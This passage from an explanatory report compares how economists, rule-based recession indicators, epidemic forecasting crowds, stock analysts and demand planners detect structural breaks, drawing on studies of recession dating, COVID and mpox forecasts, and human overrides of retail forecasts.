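Hindsight affects tests of people as well, since an economist rereading the 2015 minutes knows what happened next. One remedy is to test models only on events from after their training data ends. Another is to ask people and models about events that haven't happened yet, so neither has already seen the answer. None of the three language-model studies did this or tested human forecasters alongside the models.

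A model that beat expert forecasters on such questions might still be poor at noticing breaks. A forecaster asked in February 2020 whether clothing sales would fall by a third in March would already know which change to consider, whereas the manager of a deployed model has to think of that question unprompted.

### Public news and private knowledge

Language models can probably remove much of people's advantage when the outside information is public and written. A program that read the lockdown announcement could have flagged the shop's clothing forecast as quickly as the manager did, then checked every other forecast in the chain, which no manager would have had time to do. The program would need information about each model's assumptions, because the announcement did not mention sales forecasts.

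Reading more news also creates more opportunities for false alarms. When a market-data detector raised an alarm, Yi and colleagues asked the language model whether the surrounding minutes contained a plausible explanation, and told it to be permissive. It accepted 8 of PCMCI's 13 alarms. Without that instruction, it accepted 5 but missed the two policy turns that only PCMCI had found. A shop's program would have a similar problem with a news feed that mentions bad weather, a strike or a rival's sale almost every day.

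People keep an advantage when nobody has written the information down. A shop manager may hear from a delivery driver that a rival is about to open next door, or notice that the road outside has closed. Firms could record more of this for a monitor to read, as the invented company did with its memo. But someone has to realize the information matters before writing the memo, and that person could then flag the forecast themselves.

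## Recessions, epidemics and earnings

For decades, some economists have publicly announced the start of US recessions, and others have designed formal rules to detect them. Both approaches have left dated records of the same events, which the benchmarks with human annotators could not provide. A recession isn't always a structural break in the strict sense, because the economy usually starts growing again within a year or two. But a model that learned to forecast demand or loan defaults during a long expansion may fail when the expansion ends. Like the economists, its owner then has to rely on figures that arrive late, and one weak month may mean nothing.

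### The committee

Since 1978, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, has dated US recessions. It looks for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It studies monthly figures for employment, income, consumer spending, sales and industrial production, but has no fixed formula for weighing them.

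According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee took 4 to 12 months to announce each of the six peaks since 1980, about 7 on average, and 8 to 21 months to announce the troughs, about 15 on average. The committee deliberately waits until no doubt remains and the statistical agencies have made their usual revisions, and it has never changed a date that it announced. On 8 July 1981 it announced that the 1980 recession had ended a year earlier, and it later decided that the economy had peaked again in July 1981.

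### Models with two hidden states

Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger tested a well-known automated alternative in 2008. Their Markov-switching model assumes that the economy is in one of two hidden states, expansion or recession. Each state has its own average growth rate, and each month there is a fixed chance of moving from one to the other. The model combines four monthly series into one measure of activity, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each state, much as in the urn experiments. Chauvet and Piger declared a recession only after its probability had stayed above 80% for three months.

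Using the figures available at the time of each past recession, the model closely matched the committee's dates. It identified troughs much sooner than the committee did, but was not consistently faster at peaks. The three-month condition contributes to the delay, as does one of the four series, sales, which is published about two months late. Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, notes that the model signalled the next recession, the Great Recession, in January 2009, a year after it began and a month after the committee announced it.

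In *Monitoring recessions* (2021), Li, Sheng and Yang applied quickest detection to the same problem. Across five recessions, their method identified peaks about four months before the committee announced them and troughs about ten months before, with no false alarms. It was about five months faster than a Markov-switching model at peaks and two months faster at troughs. These figures imply that the Markov-switching model was about a month slower than the committee at peaks but eight months faster at troughs.

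The gains are largest at troughs because the committee waits longest to announce them. If it declared a recession over and activity fell again, it would have to decide whether the second fall was a new recession or part of the old one. Such a method would therefore help a firm more in deciding whether to bring back a pre-recession model than in deciding whether to switch it off.

### Rules that watch the labour market

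Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed a much simpler rule in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It uses only the unemployment rate:

indicator = average rate over the last 3 months − lowest such average in the past 12 months

The Sahm rule signals a recession when the smoothed unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the past year. It is similar in form to Page's CUSUM, which measures how far the sum of all the scores so far is above the lowest value that sum has reached. The main difference is that the Sahm rule uses only about the past year of data.

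Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, combine unemployment with job vacancies, which usually fall as unemployment rises. They measure how far unemployment has risen from its low of the past year and how far vacancies have fallen from their high, then take the smaller number. A recession may have started when that number reaches 0.3 points. False movements in the two series seldom coincide, so the threshold can be lower, which helps offset the delay of waiting for both to move. In June 2003, for example, the unemployment indicator reached 0.5 points without a recession, while the combined indicator stayed just below 0.3.

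Michaillat later automated the choice of rule. His program builds 95,832 indicators from unemployment and vacancies and keeps those that would have identified every past recession without a false alarm. To choose among these, it uses the selection method that would have worked best on later episodes. He then replayed the program from 1978, giving it only the data up to each starting date. The program issues a first warning when a recession becomes possible and a final one when it classifies the recession as certain.

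The table gives the delay in months from the first month of each recession. The committee counts from the peak, one month earlier, so its delays are a month shorter here. A negative number means the rule's date came before the official start.

| Recession began | NBER committee | Sahm rule | Michaillat–Saez rule | Program's first warning | Program's final warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
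| August 1981 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| August 1990 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| April 2001 | 7 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| January 2008 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| March 2020 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

The committee's delays run to the day of its announcement, while the others run to the month that the data describe. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes those data early in the following month, so the delays in the other four columns should be about a month longer for a fair comparison. Those in the Sahm and Michaillat–Saez columns may need to be two months longer, because Michaillat and Saez dated a signal a month earlier if the indicator had been closer to the threshold the month before.

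In 2020 this made a large difference. The unemployment survey covers the week that includes the 12th of the month, so the March survey missed most of the lockdowns, and the Sahm indicator reached only about 0.3. It passed 0.5 with the April figures, published on 8 May, so the zero in the table represents a delay of about two months. By then the recession was over, since the committee later put the trough in April. The committee announced the recession on 8 June, but neither the announcement nor the rule was needed to detect it, because claims for unemployment insurance had already reached unprecedented levels in the last two weeks of March.

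### What the head start is worth

The committee puts accuracy ahead of speed, so it isn't fair to compare its announcement with an early signal that might be wrong. Michaillat's program allows a closer comparison because it reports two degrees of confidence. Its lower threshold is the highest value the indicator has reached outside a recession. Its upper threshold is the highest that would still have detected every past recession. Between the two, the stated probability of a recession rises linearly from 0% to 100%.

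The program's first warnings came 5.2 months before the committee's announcements on average, but its final warnings came only 1.5 months before. The data take a month to appear, which reduces that lead to about two weeks. In the recession that began in August 1981, the program didn't reach certainty until June 1982, five months after the committee's announcement. Most of this rule's apparent advantage over the economists therefore comes from warning on weaker evidence. Such warnings can be very useful to a firm that only has to check its model, but less useful to one that would have to shut the model down.

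The committee's decisions are also treated as the correct answers, as the human annotators' labels are in the Turing benchmark. A rule therefore raises a false alarm whenever it signals a recession that the committee never declares, but the committee can't raise one because it is measured against its own decisions.

### Rules chosen after the event

Sahm chose her threshold after seeing all but the last of the recessions in the table, and Michaillat and Saez chose theirs after seeing all six. A rule that fits past recessions is easy to find. In *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, Sikand and Zhang (2026) tried nearly 11 million combinations of indicator and threshold on US output figures and found 137,457 that identified all 12 recessions from 1947 to 2021 without a false alarm.

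These fits do reflect a real signal of recessions in the labour-market data, though. In the slides *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* (2025), Michaillat ran an earlier version of his method on the dates when 15 former First Ladies died, which have nothing to do with the labour market. Even the most consistent rules had timing errors with a standard deviation of more than 40 years. But a perfect record on past recessions is weak evidence of which of the many rules will work on the next one.

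Michaillat compared 34 ways of selecting a rule for detecting recessions, and the seven that chose the rules with the earliest warnings in past recessions did worst on later episodes. The worst method picked the single fastest rule, which gave an average recession probability of about 96% during 2023 and 2024, when the labour market slowed but no recession followed. A firm could make the same mistake by picking a drift monitor because it would have caught the last three breaks soonest.

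Michaillat's replay removes much of this hindsight, but not all. At each date, the program used only earlier data. But Michaillat knew the whole history when he designed the program, as he acknowledges, and had already learned from his work with Saez that combining unemployment with vacancies fits the past well.

Testing a rule on revised figures gives it another unfair advantage. Hamilton (2010), in *Calling Recessions in Real Time*, stressed that a test should use the figures as the agencies first released them. In January 2002, the published output figures gave no clear sign that there had been a recession the year before. By the end of 2002, revised figures showed output falling for three quarters in a row. After still later revisions, the 2001 recession doesn't contain even two consecutive quarters of decline. A popular rule of thumb requires two such quarters, so it would have indicated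 no recession, then a recession, then no recession again. Unemployment figures are revised much less, which is a good reason to use them.

### The false alarm of 2024

On 2 August 2024, a weak jobs report pushed the Sahm rule's indicator to 0.53, above the 0.5 threshold that signals a recession. This was the rule's first real test after the pandemic. The signal depended partly on rounding. Michaillat and Saez used the unrounded unemployment rate and calculated 0.49 for the same month, although their figure passed 0.5 a month later.

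Days before the report, Sahm herself said the rule was probably overstating the weakness because immigration and the pandemic had changed the supply of workers (Fortune, 2024). After it, *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reported that she was not concerned that the country was in a recession at that moment. The committee never declared one. The Congressional Research Service (2024) pointed out that output had grown at annual rates of 1.4% and 2.8% in the first two quarters and that the committee's main indicators did not look like a recession either.

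Sahm's explanation describes a structural break in the monitor itself. In past recessions, unemployment rose mainly because firms cut jobs. But the rate can also rise while employment is still growing, if many people start looking for work at once. The historical relation between unemployment and recessions that the rule relies on then no longer holds. Because a monitor is itself a model, the break that a firm hopes it will catch may also invalidate its baseline.

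Adding vacancies did not solve the problem, because vacancies had been unusually high after the pandemic and were falling as unemployment rose. Michaillat and Saez put the probability of a recession at 48% in August 2024. The same figures gave 80% with an upper threshold chosen to fit recessions back to 1929 instead of 1960. In Michaillat's replay, the program's recession probability reached 100% in July 2024, and the earlier version in his slides still gave 71% in September 2025. After he added the slowdown to its training data, the program selected another rule, which gives 0% for the same period. That result was almost guaranteed, because the program discards any rule that raises a false alarm on its training data.

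Before anyone knew the outcome, Sahm said her own rule should be set aside, and she was right. In 2008 the economist Edward Leamer trusted a set of threshold rules that were wrong. That August, seven months into the recession, he argued that the data did not show one and mocked Warren Buffett and others who thought it had begun. The people who used their own judgment were right in both cases, but two well-known cases can't show how often such judgment fails.

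The rule has also worked poorly outside the United States. In *Can the Sahm rule indicator signal recession in OECD countries?*, Miyahara and Betschka (2026) tested it in 32 countries, with a separate threshold for each. It signalled about two-thirds of recessions in their early months, and about a third of its alerts came outside recessions. These results may overstate the rule's accuracy, because Miyahara and Betschka chose each country's threshold to fit that country's past. In *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (Sikand and Zhang, 2026), the American version detected only 4 of Japan's 11 recessions. Rules fitted to Japanese data detected all 11 without a false alarm, but Sikand and Zhang had again searched through 95,832 indicators to find them.

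### Economists who forecast in public

Professional forecasters are a fairer human comparison than the committee, because their clients want early calls and tolerate some mistakes. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey on 7–11 March 2008, 36 of 51 economists said the United States was already in a recession. That was about nine months before the committee's announcement and ten months before the Markov-switching model's signal. The economists were also about as fast as the best simple rule, the Sahm rule, which dates that recession to February but would have needed figures published in March or April.

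People also raise false alarms, though these are harder to count. In October 2022, economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal put the chance of a recession within a year at 63% on average, and no recession came. This was a forecast rather than a claim that something had already changed, so it isn't strictly a false detection, but a manager who had retrained a demand model in response would have had the same trouble as after one.

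Forecasters do much worse when a recession lies further ahead. *Forecasting Recessions* (Rudebusch and Williams, 2009) found that a simple model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates predicted US recessions a few quarters ahead better than professional forecasters did. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) studied forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Economists usually realized that a recession year would be worse than others, but they greatly underestimated how bad it would be until the year was almost over. Private forecasters and official bodies missed recessions about equally.

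However, models based on interest rates aren't a dependable replacement for the economists. One put the chance of a recession at 50% in April 2007, then steadily lowered it to 0.1% by 20 August 2008, less than a month before Lehman Brothers collapsed.

### Crowds and models in an epidemic

Epidemics offer many more comparisons than recessions because forecasters can make predictions every week and soon learn the results. During the COVID-19 pandemic, research groups sent their forecasts to public forecast hubs, which combined them into an ensemble. Some researchers also asked groups of people to forecast the same numbers using their own judgment.

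A forecaster gives a range for each number as well as a best guess, and the usual score penalizes both wide ranges and misses. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

penalty = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the range)

Suppose two forecasters each give an 80% range for next week's cases, so that α is 0.2. The first gives 100,000 to 140,000 and the second gives 90,000 to 160,000. If 150,000 people test positive, the first forecaster's penalty is the width of the range, 40,000, plus 2/α, or ten, times the 10,000 by which it missed, for a total of 140,000. The second's penalty is 70,000, the width alone, because the range included the result. The weighted interval score averages such penalties over several ranges, together with the error of the best guess. It therefore penalizes forecasters who stay confident through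 a break, but it doesn't record when anyone first noticed the break.

Bosse and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, scored forecasts made by a small crowd of researchers and volunteers during the winter of 2020–21. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's score (lower is better) was 0.89 times that of the hub's model ensemble for cases and 1.26 times for deaths. The crowd was generally overconfident, but its forecasts of cases were the best at every horizon from one to four weeks.

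The proposed explanation for the crowd's success is that people could take account of measures on the day they were announced. On 28 October 2020 the German government announced a partial lockdown starting on 2 November. Someone forecasting on 2 November could lower their estimate immediately. A model that used only case counts could not adjust until fewer people had caught the virus, fallen ill, taken a test and appeared in the statistics. The shop manager who heard about the British lockdown had the same advantage.

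The results for deaths fit this explanation. Most people who will die in the next two weeks have already been infected, so the case counts contain much of the information. A model can calculate the delay and the proportion who die more consistently than a person can, and news of a lockdown changes that forecast very little. But the study did not test this explanation by giving the news to some forecasters and withholding it from others. The crowd may also have forecast cases better because its members understood testing or holiday reporting, or because averaging several people's guesses removes individual errors.

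Adding human forecasts to US models also improved predictions of cases, but made little difference to predictions of deaths. For *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew and colleagues (2022) collected monthly forecasts from two crowds between January and June 2021 and combined them with the models in the US hub. The first round took place in January, when the winter wave was peaking.

Models most need help at turning points. Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, analysed about 9.7 million model forecasts and found that they generally performed worst when case numbers were changing rapidly. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half. At a peak, a model that extends recent growth makes the opposite error and forecasts too many cases. A person who knows that schools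 have closed has a reason to expect the peak. But the studies with human crowds each covered only a few months, so they include very few peaks, and a forecaster can miss all of them and still have a good average score.

News can also mislead forecasters. England planned to lift most of its remaining restrictions on 19 July 2021. The day before, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson said that Britain would almost inevitably reach 100,000 cases a day. Reported cases had just peaked at about 55,000 and soon fell sharply. A forecaster who ignored the planned reopening would have done better than one who raised their forecast because of it. In a follow-up study of Britain from May to August 2021, Bosse and colleagues found that their human crowd did about as well overall as the European hub's ensemble, but without the clear advantage on cases that it had shown in Germany and Poland.

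### Mpox and the most recent number

People's outside information should be most useful at the start of an outbreak, when models have little data. McAndrew and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, tested this after mpox began spreading in countries where it had been rare. Between 19 May and 31 July 2022, they collected 1,275 forecasts from 442 people and compared the combined forecast with three simple models. The first was a random walk, whose central forecast for any future date is the latest number. The second extended recent trends, and the third assumed that cases doubled at a steady rate.

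The crowd's forecasts were more accurate than all three models' from two to eight weeks ahead, but the random walk was more accurate than the crowd one week ahead. Little changes in a week, so people who adjusted the latest figure mostly added noise. Over longer periods the growth of the outbreak mattered more, and people could foresee some of it.

Individual forecasters still tended to underestimate how much the mpox outbreak would grow, which resembles the underreaction in the urn experiments when change is common and the signal is clear. The crowd's median moved towards the correct answer over time, but its stated uncertainty barely narrowed. The forecasters had beaten very simple benchmarks, and a research team with a specialized mpox model might have done better than both.

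### Analysts and company earnings

Stock analysts have more outside information than almost any other forecasters. They question a company's managers, follow its competitors and often receive the managers' guidance on the coming quarter. De Silva and Thesmar (2024), in *Noise in Expectations*, found that analysts' earnings forecasts were more accurate than statistical ones in the short run and less accurate in the long run. The analysts' information advantage faded quickly at longer horizons, while bias and random error in their judgments grew.

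Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, found a similar bias when they used machine-learning forecasts as a benchmark. Analysts' earnings forecasts were too high on average, and by more at longer horizons. Analysts may therefore notice a break in a company's business and still be slow to lower their estimates for the following years.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built a program that forecast stock returns from company disclosures, industry trends and economic data, and compared its forecasts with those implied by analysts' target prices. The program beat most analysts overall. It did best where public information was plentiful, because it could process more of it than a person could. Analysts did better when a company was in financial distress or relied heavily on intangible assets such as patents and brands,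 where knowledge of the particular business mattered more.

A company's past is especially unlikely to predict its future during financial distress, so analysts' success there suggests that they can be useful after a break. The study scored forecast accuracy, not when anyone recognized a change, so it doesn't show that analysts notice a break sooner than the program. Combining the analysts' forecasts with the program's also reduced extreme errors, which a firm may value more than a small improvement in the average error.

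## Human overrides of forecasts in firms

A planner who changes a model's forecast before the firm uses it is in effect claiming that the model has missed something. Many firms keep both the original number and the changed one, so anyone can check the claim once the sales figures arrive. Override records therefore show how often planners were wrong, which is information that most evidence about people at work lacks.

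An override improves a forecast only if the outcome is closer to the new number than to the old one. If a shop's model forecasts sales of 100 coats and the manager raises the forecast to 200, the change helps only if the shop sells more than 150. When the model's errors are as likely to be high as low, a tiny change in a random direction helps about half the time, and a large random change helps less often. A planner whose overrides help half the time may therefore know very little that the model doesn't.

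### Four companies in Britain

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies where planners could change the software's forecasts. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

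*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier account of the research for practitioners, describes how the planners worked at a national retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Planners at the food company changed 91% of the forecasts. The drug company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

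At the firms other than the retailer, the planners' changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, with each error measured as a percentage of actual sales. If the planners had made only their downward changes, the improvement would have been more than 20 points. Over a third of their upward changes went in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and the firm sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing often encouraged. They looked for evidence that planners had misjudged when a promotion would take effect, but found none.

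Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes did better because planners know senior managers will notice if one goes badly wrong, so they tend to make one only when they have reliable information. Many small changes looked more like tinkering. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts they see first, then accept the later ones as they tire.

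Some planners also assumed that a break had made their older data useless. At one company, planners never fitted a statistical method to data more than three years old because "back then the trends were different". Fildes and Goodwin saw no sign that anyone had tested whether the trends had changed, or whether they had changed enough to justify discarding the older data. Sometimes planners used only the last six months of data, which gave the methods little chance of finding a pattern.

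### Stock decisions that look like forecasts

The retailer's upward changes to forecasts raised the average error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. But the planners were often guarding against running out of stock rather than predicting the most likely level of sales. They might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 because 550 units would cover all but the most extreme demand. They called the result a forecast, so a sensible precaution counted as an error. The precaution may still have been too large, because the planners had never worked out how much extra stock was worth holding.

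In experiments, experienced forecasters also confuse predicting demand with deciding how much to stock. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, tested 313 people, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters. Participants tended to overestimate demand when the target for keeping products in stock was high, particularly during promotions. Some upward overrides that look like errors in predicting demand may therefore reflect a fear of running out of stock.

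### A wider set of firms

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human changes typically reduced bias and improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Downward changes usually helped, especially large ones, while upward changes were again more likely to make forecasts worse.

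Results varied widely around the average. Fahimnia and colleagues cite an earlier version of the analysis in which the figure for improved accuracy, apparently the share of products that benefited, ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across the datasets. A firm can't tell from the overall average whether its own planners resemble the best group or the worst, so it would have to compare their changes with its own sales.

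Planners seemed to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues, and there was little evidence that they made good use of information the software lacked. In a talk about the research, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) listed a large error in the previous forecast as one possible reason for adjusting the next one. Such a reaction may be system neglect, but it would be correct after a real break, and the planner might not be able to tell whether one had happened.

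Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets used a program to remove systematic bias from forecasts that planners had changed, and this improved the forecasts. A firm could therefore keep the planner's information and still reduce the effect of the planner's optimism.

### Thirty million grocery forecasts

Many of these companies used fairly simple software, so planners might add less to a modern machine-learning system. In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied one such system at a large European grocery retailer, using 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one shop on one day. On average, the planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy.

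Planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, or roughly 1.5 million, and only half of the changes helped, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the researchers' university. Planners paid more attention to expensive products, fresh food and discounts. Large increases, such as doubling the forecast, were common but often inaccurate, while large decreases were rarer and generally more accurate.

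One problem was that planners often adjusted for weather and discounts when the system had already accounted for them. If the model raises an ice cream forecast from 100 to 140 because the day will be hot, and a planner adds another 40 for the same reason, the final forecast of 180 counts the effect of the heat twice.

KLU reports that outside information about local events or competitors' actions could raise planners' chance of making a better forecast to more than 70%. That is still well below the near-certainty in Meehl's broken-leg example, because a planner may know that a festival is coming without knowing how many visitors will buy milk.

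### The spare-parts experiment

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at a chain that sells car parts. An algorithm used forecasts to plan the chain's stock. For some products, merchants could change the forecast before the algorithm used it. For the others, the algorithm worked without human intervention. Letting merchants change the forecasts raised profit by an average of 4.92%.

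Ordinary override records can't provide this figure. They show the original forecast, but not the profit the firm would have made from stock it didn't order. In the experiment, the algorithm handled similar products on its own, which provided a comparison.

In a web appendix, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele set out when a merchant's changes make forecasts more accurate. Let ε be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let η be the amount the merchant adds. Apart from any effect on bias, the variance of the error after the change is

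var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 · cov(ε, η)

The second term, var(η), is always positive, so merchants' changes add noise. The changes reduce the total only if merchants lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, consistently enough that cov(ε, η) is below −½ · var(η). A merchant can therefore have real private information and still make the forecasts worse.

The merchants easily passed this test. The variance of their changes was 2,361, so the covariance had to be below −1,181, and it was −2,065. Their changes reduced the variance of the error by 1,768. The changes were also about the right size overall, since shrinking each one by an eighth would have increased the reduction only to 1,806. The average change was only 0.32 units, so the gain did not come from correcting a general tendency to forecast too high or too low.

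The benefit varied widely across products. Among 521 products still in their sales growth stage, the average squared error was 61% lower when merchants could intervene. Among established products as a whole, the error was practically unchanged. About two-thirds of the profit gain came from the tenth of products with the highest gross margin, which had also supplied about 62% of the chain's margin the year before. Overrides appear to have reduced profit for several groups of low-margin products.

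*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) reports an earlier experiment at a car-parts retailer with the opposite overall result. Overrides significantly reduced profitability, although merchants again beat the software on products in their growth stage. Merchants in that experiment overrode the software's decisions, whereas in the later one they changed a forecast and the algorithm worked out the stock. They may be better at judging demand than at deciding what to do about it, but other differences between the experiments could also explain the results.

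### Why merchants gained and grocery planners did not

The grocery study measured accuracy, and the later spare-parts experiment also measured profit, which can change differently from accuracy. Being one unit short of an expensive part may cost a firm far more than having one too many of a cheap part, yet both count as an error of one unit. A firm could therefore profit from overrides that improve forecasts for only a few valuable products.

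But the choice of measure can't explain the whole difference, because the merchants also made the forecasts for high-margin and growth products more accurate. The difference also isn't due to the merchants intervening less often, since they changed the forecasts for about four in five established products, compared with one in 20 forecasts at the grocery retailer.

A more convincing explanation is the kind of information the merchants and grocery planners had. The experiment involved 24 merchants and 17,476 products, so a merchant could know a good deal about the more valuable ones. For new products with little sales history, that knowledge could make up for data the algorithm lacked. Grocery planners worked with daily sales in individual shops, where much of the variation is random, and they often reacted to information the system had already used.

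A firm could reduce this double counting by asking planners how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that only they have, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes this approach. In a mathematical model, it makes the final prediction more accurate because people's judgments contain random error. In practice, planners would first have to know what the algorithm already takes into account.

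### Thin data and uncertain demand

Another study of a car-parts retailer looked more closely at when managers should intervene. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues describe a model that recommends which parts each shop should stock. The firm supplies nearly half a million parts, but a typical shop has room for about 25,000. In the product category they studied, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations.

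Managers made the right choice in 53% of decisions. In about 10%, they accepted a recommendation they could have improved, and in 38%, they overrode one when they probably shouldn't have. If the 38% includes every mistaken override, only about one override in five was right. On that assumption, managers overrode about half of the recommendations that needed changing and 47% of those that didn't, so they could barely tell the two groups apart.

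Managers' overrides were more useful when parts were new or demand was volatile, and in these cases they improved stocking decisions. Managers also intervened slightly more often in these cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a new part than for a five-year-old one, a difference of only two or three percentage points at these override rates. Managers had some sense of when the model was weak, but this did little to reduce their overrides in other cases.

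Some overrides reflected what shop owners wanted. Owners of independent shops were more worried about cash and saw the model as a way to sell them more stock. Managers' overrides reduced the stock only 7% of the time for company-owned shops, compared with 37% for independent shops. Managers often left out parts that would probably have sold. Downward changes worked well in the demand-forecasting studies but did harm here because they reflected the owners' preferences rather than new information about demand.

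*Predictive Analytics* (2023), a summary of the research by the accountancy bodies AICPA and CIMA, reports that specialists whose dedicated role was choosing stock made worse decisions than generalists. It emphasizes access to varied information that the model can't capture, which generalists may be more likely to have.

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found the opposite pattern for new products. They ran an experiment at a large consumer-goods company that supplied a Chinese online retailer. Over 50 weeks, a machine-learning system forecast weekly demand for 1,888 products. It worked alone on 873. Human forecasters could intervene at two of the six forecasting steps for another 746, and they took part in all six for the remaining 269. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience.

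The table gives the estimated forecast errors. For the two-week forecasts, 0.50 means an average error of half of actual demand.

| Product and horizon | System alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New product, 2 weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Established product, 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| New product, 13 weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established product, 13 weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

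People were least useful for new products at short horizons, where involving them throughout more than doubled the error. Limited involvement helped with short-horizon forecasts for established products. Revilla and colleagues concluded that involving people throughout worked best for established products at long horizons. The 13-week results are harder to interpret because it is unclear from the paper whether the measure is a percentage error or the ratio of forecast to actual demand. If it is a ratio, the best possible value is 1, not 0.

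The worst results for new products are also imprecise. Just over a quarter of the products were new, so the group with full human involvement probably contained only about 70 of them. The two-week error of 1.99 has a standard error of 0.50. This is good evidence that people made the forecasts worse, but it is not a precise estimate of how much worse.

The findings on new products may disagree because the products were of different kinds. A merchant might estimate demand for a new car part from the number of cars it fits. A forecaster with a new brand of shampoo has less information, and early sales may reflect the launch promotion more than lasting demand. The tasks also differed, since the car-parts managers were deciding what to stock and the forecasters in China were predicting sales in particular weeks.

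Revilla and colleagues classed products on sale for less than six months as uncertain and all others as established. An established product that had just lost its customers would therefore have counted as low uncertainty. The accuracy results all come from the final week of the experiment, in April 2020, when many products may have been in that position. The study did not separate products whose demand had changed from the rest, so it can't show whether the forecasters handled those products well.

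### Stronger reactions to AI errors

People may also judge the same error differently depending on what they think produced it. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes two laboratory experiments and a field study of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that replaced a conventional forecasting model with an AI system.

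In the laboratory, McKinley, Brau and Aloysius found that calling a system AI made no significant difference by itself, but people made larger changes to poor forecasts if they believed the forecasts came from AI. Users at the retailer also reacted more strongly to poor forecasts from the AI system, and they made larger changes to its forecasts in general. The laboratory results are better evidence that the label matters, because a firm that introduces AI may change its training or procedures at the same time.

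McKinley and colleagues attribute the stronger reaction to people's higher expectations of AI. People in their study kept using the system but corrected it more heavily, unlike those who abandoned the model in Dietvorst's experiments.

Users generally lowered forecasts that had been too high and raised those that had been too low. They also made smaller changes as a system improved. A larger correction could help after a structural break, when the errors will continue until someone retrains the model, but it would make the next forecast worse if the errors were due to chance. A firm that replaces a conventional model with AI may therefore see more overrides even if demand has not become less predictable.

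### Overrides that respond to a break

Forecasting researchers often think human judgment is most useful when a structural break occurs. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues write in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* that people's ability to spot abnormal departures from past patterns can be extremely valuable when a disruptive change makes a model's settings obsolete. Meehl's broken-leg argument supports this view, but studies of overrides barely test it.

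Most overrides respond to a coming promotion, a price change or random movement in recent sales. A promotion is usually temporary and the firm decides when it starts, so planners don't have to detect anything to adjust for one. The grocery forecasts all date from 2019, so they exclude the overrides that planners made during the pandemic. None of these studies separated out the overrides that responded to a lasting change, or measured how long after a break the first such override came.

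An overall success rate can therefore be a very misleading measure of how well a manager detects breaks. Suppose the manager of the British shop overrides 5% of daily forecasts and a real break happens once every 1,000 days, so there are about 50 overrides for each break. A manager who caught every break on the first day but was wrong the other 49 times would have a success rate of 2%, while one who judged every promotion correctly but never noticed a break would have a rate of 100%.

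A firm could measure its planners' detection delay if it kept the original forecast, the date of each change and the reason for it. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Without the reasons, a firm can't tell from its records whether a planner cut a forecast because a rival was about to open next door or just made a lucky guess.

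## What happened to deployed systems in 2020

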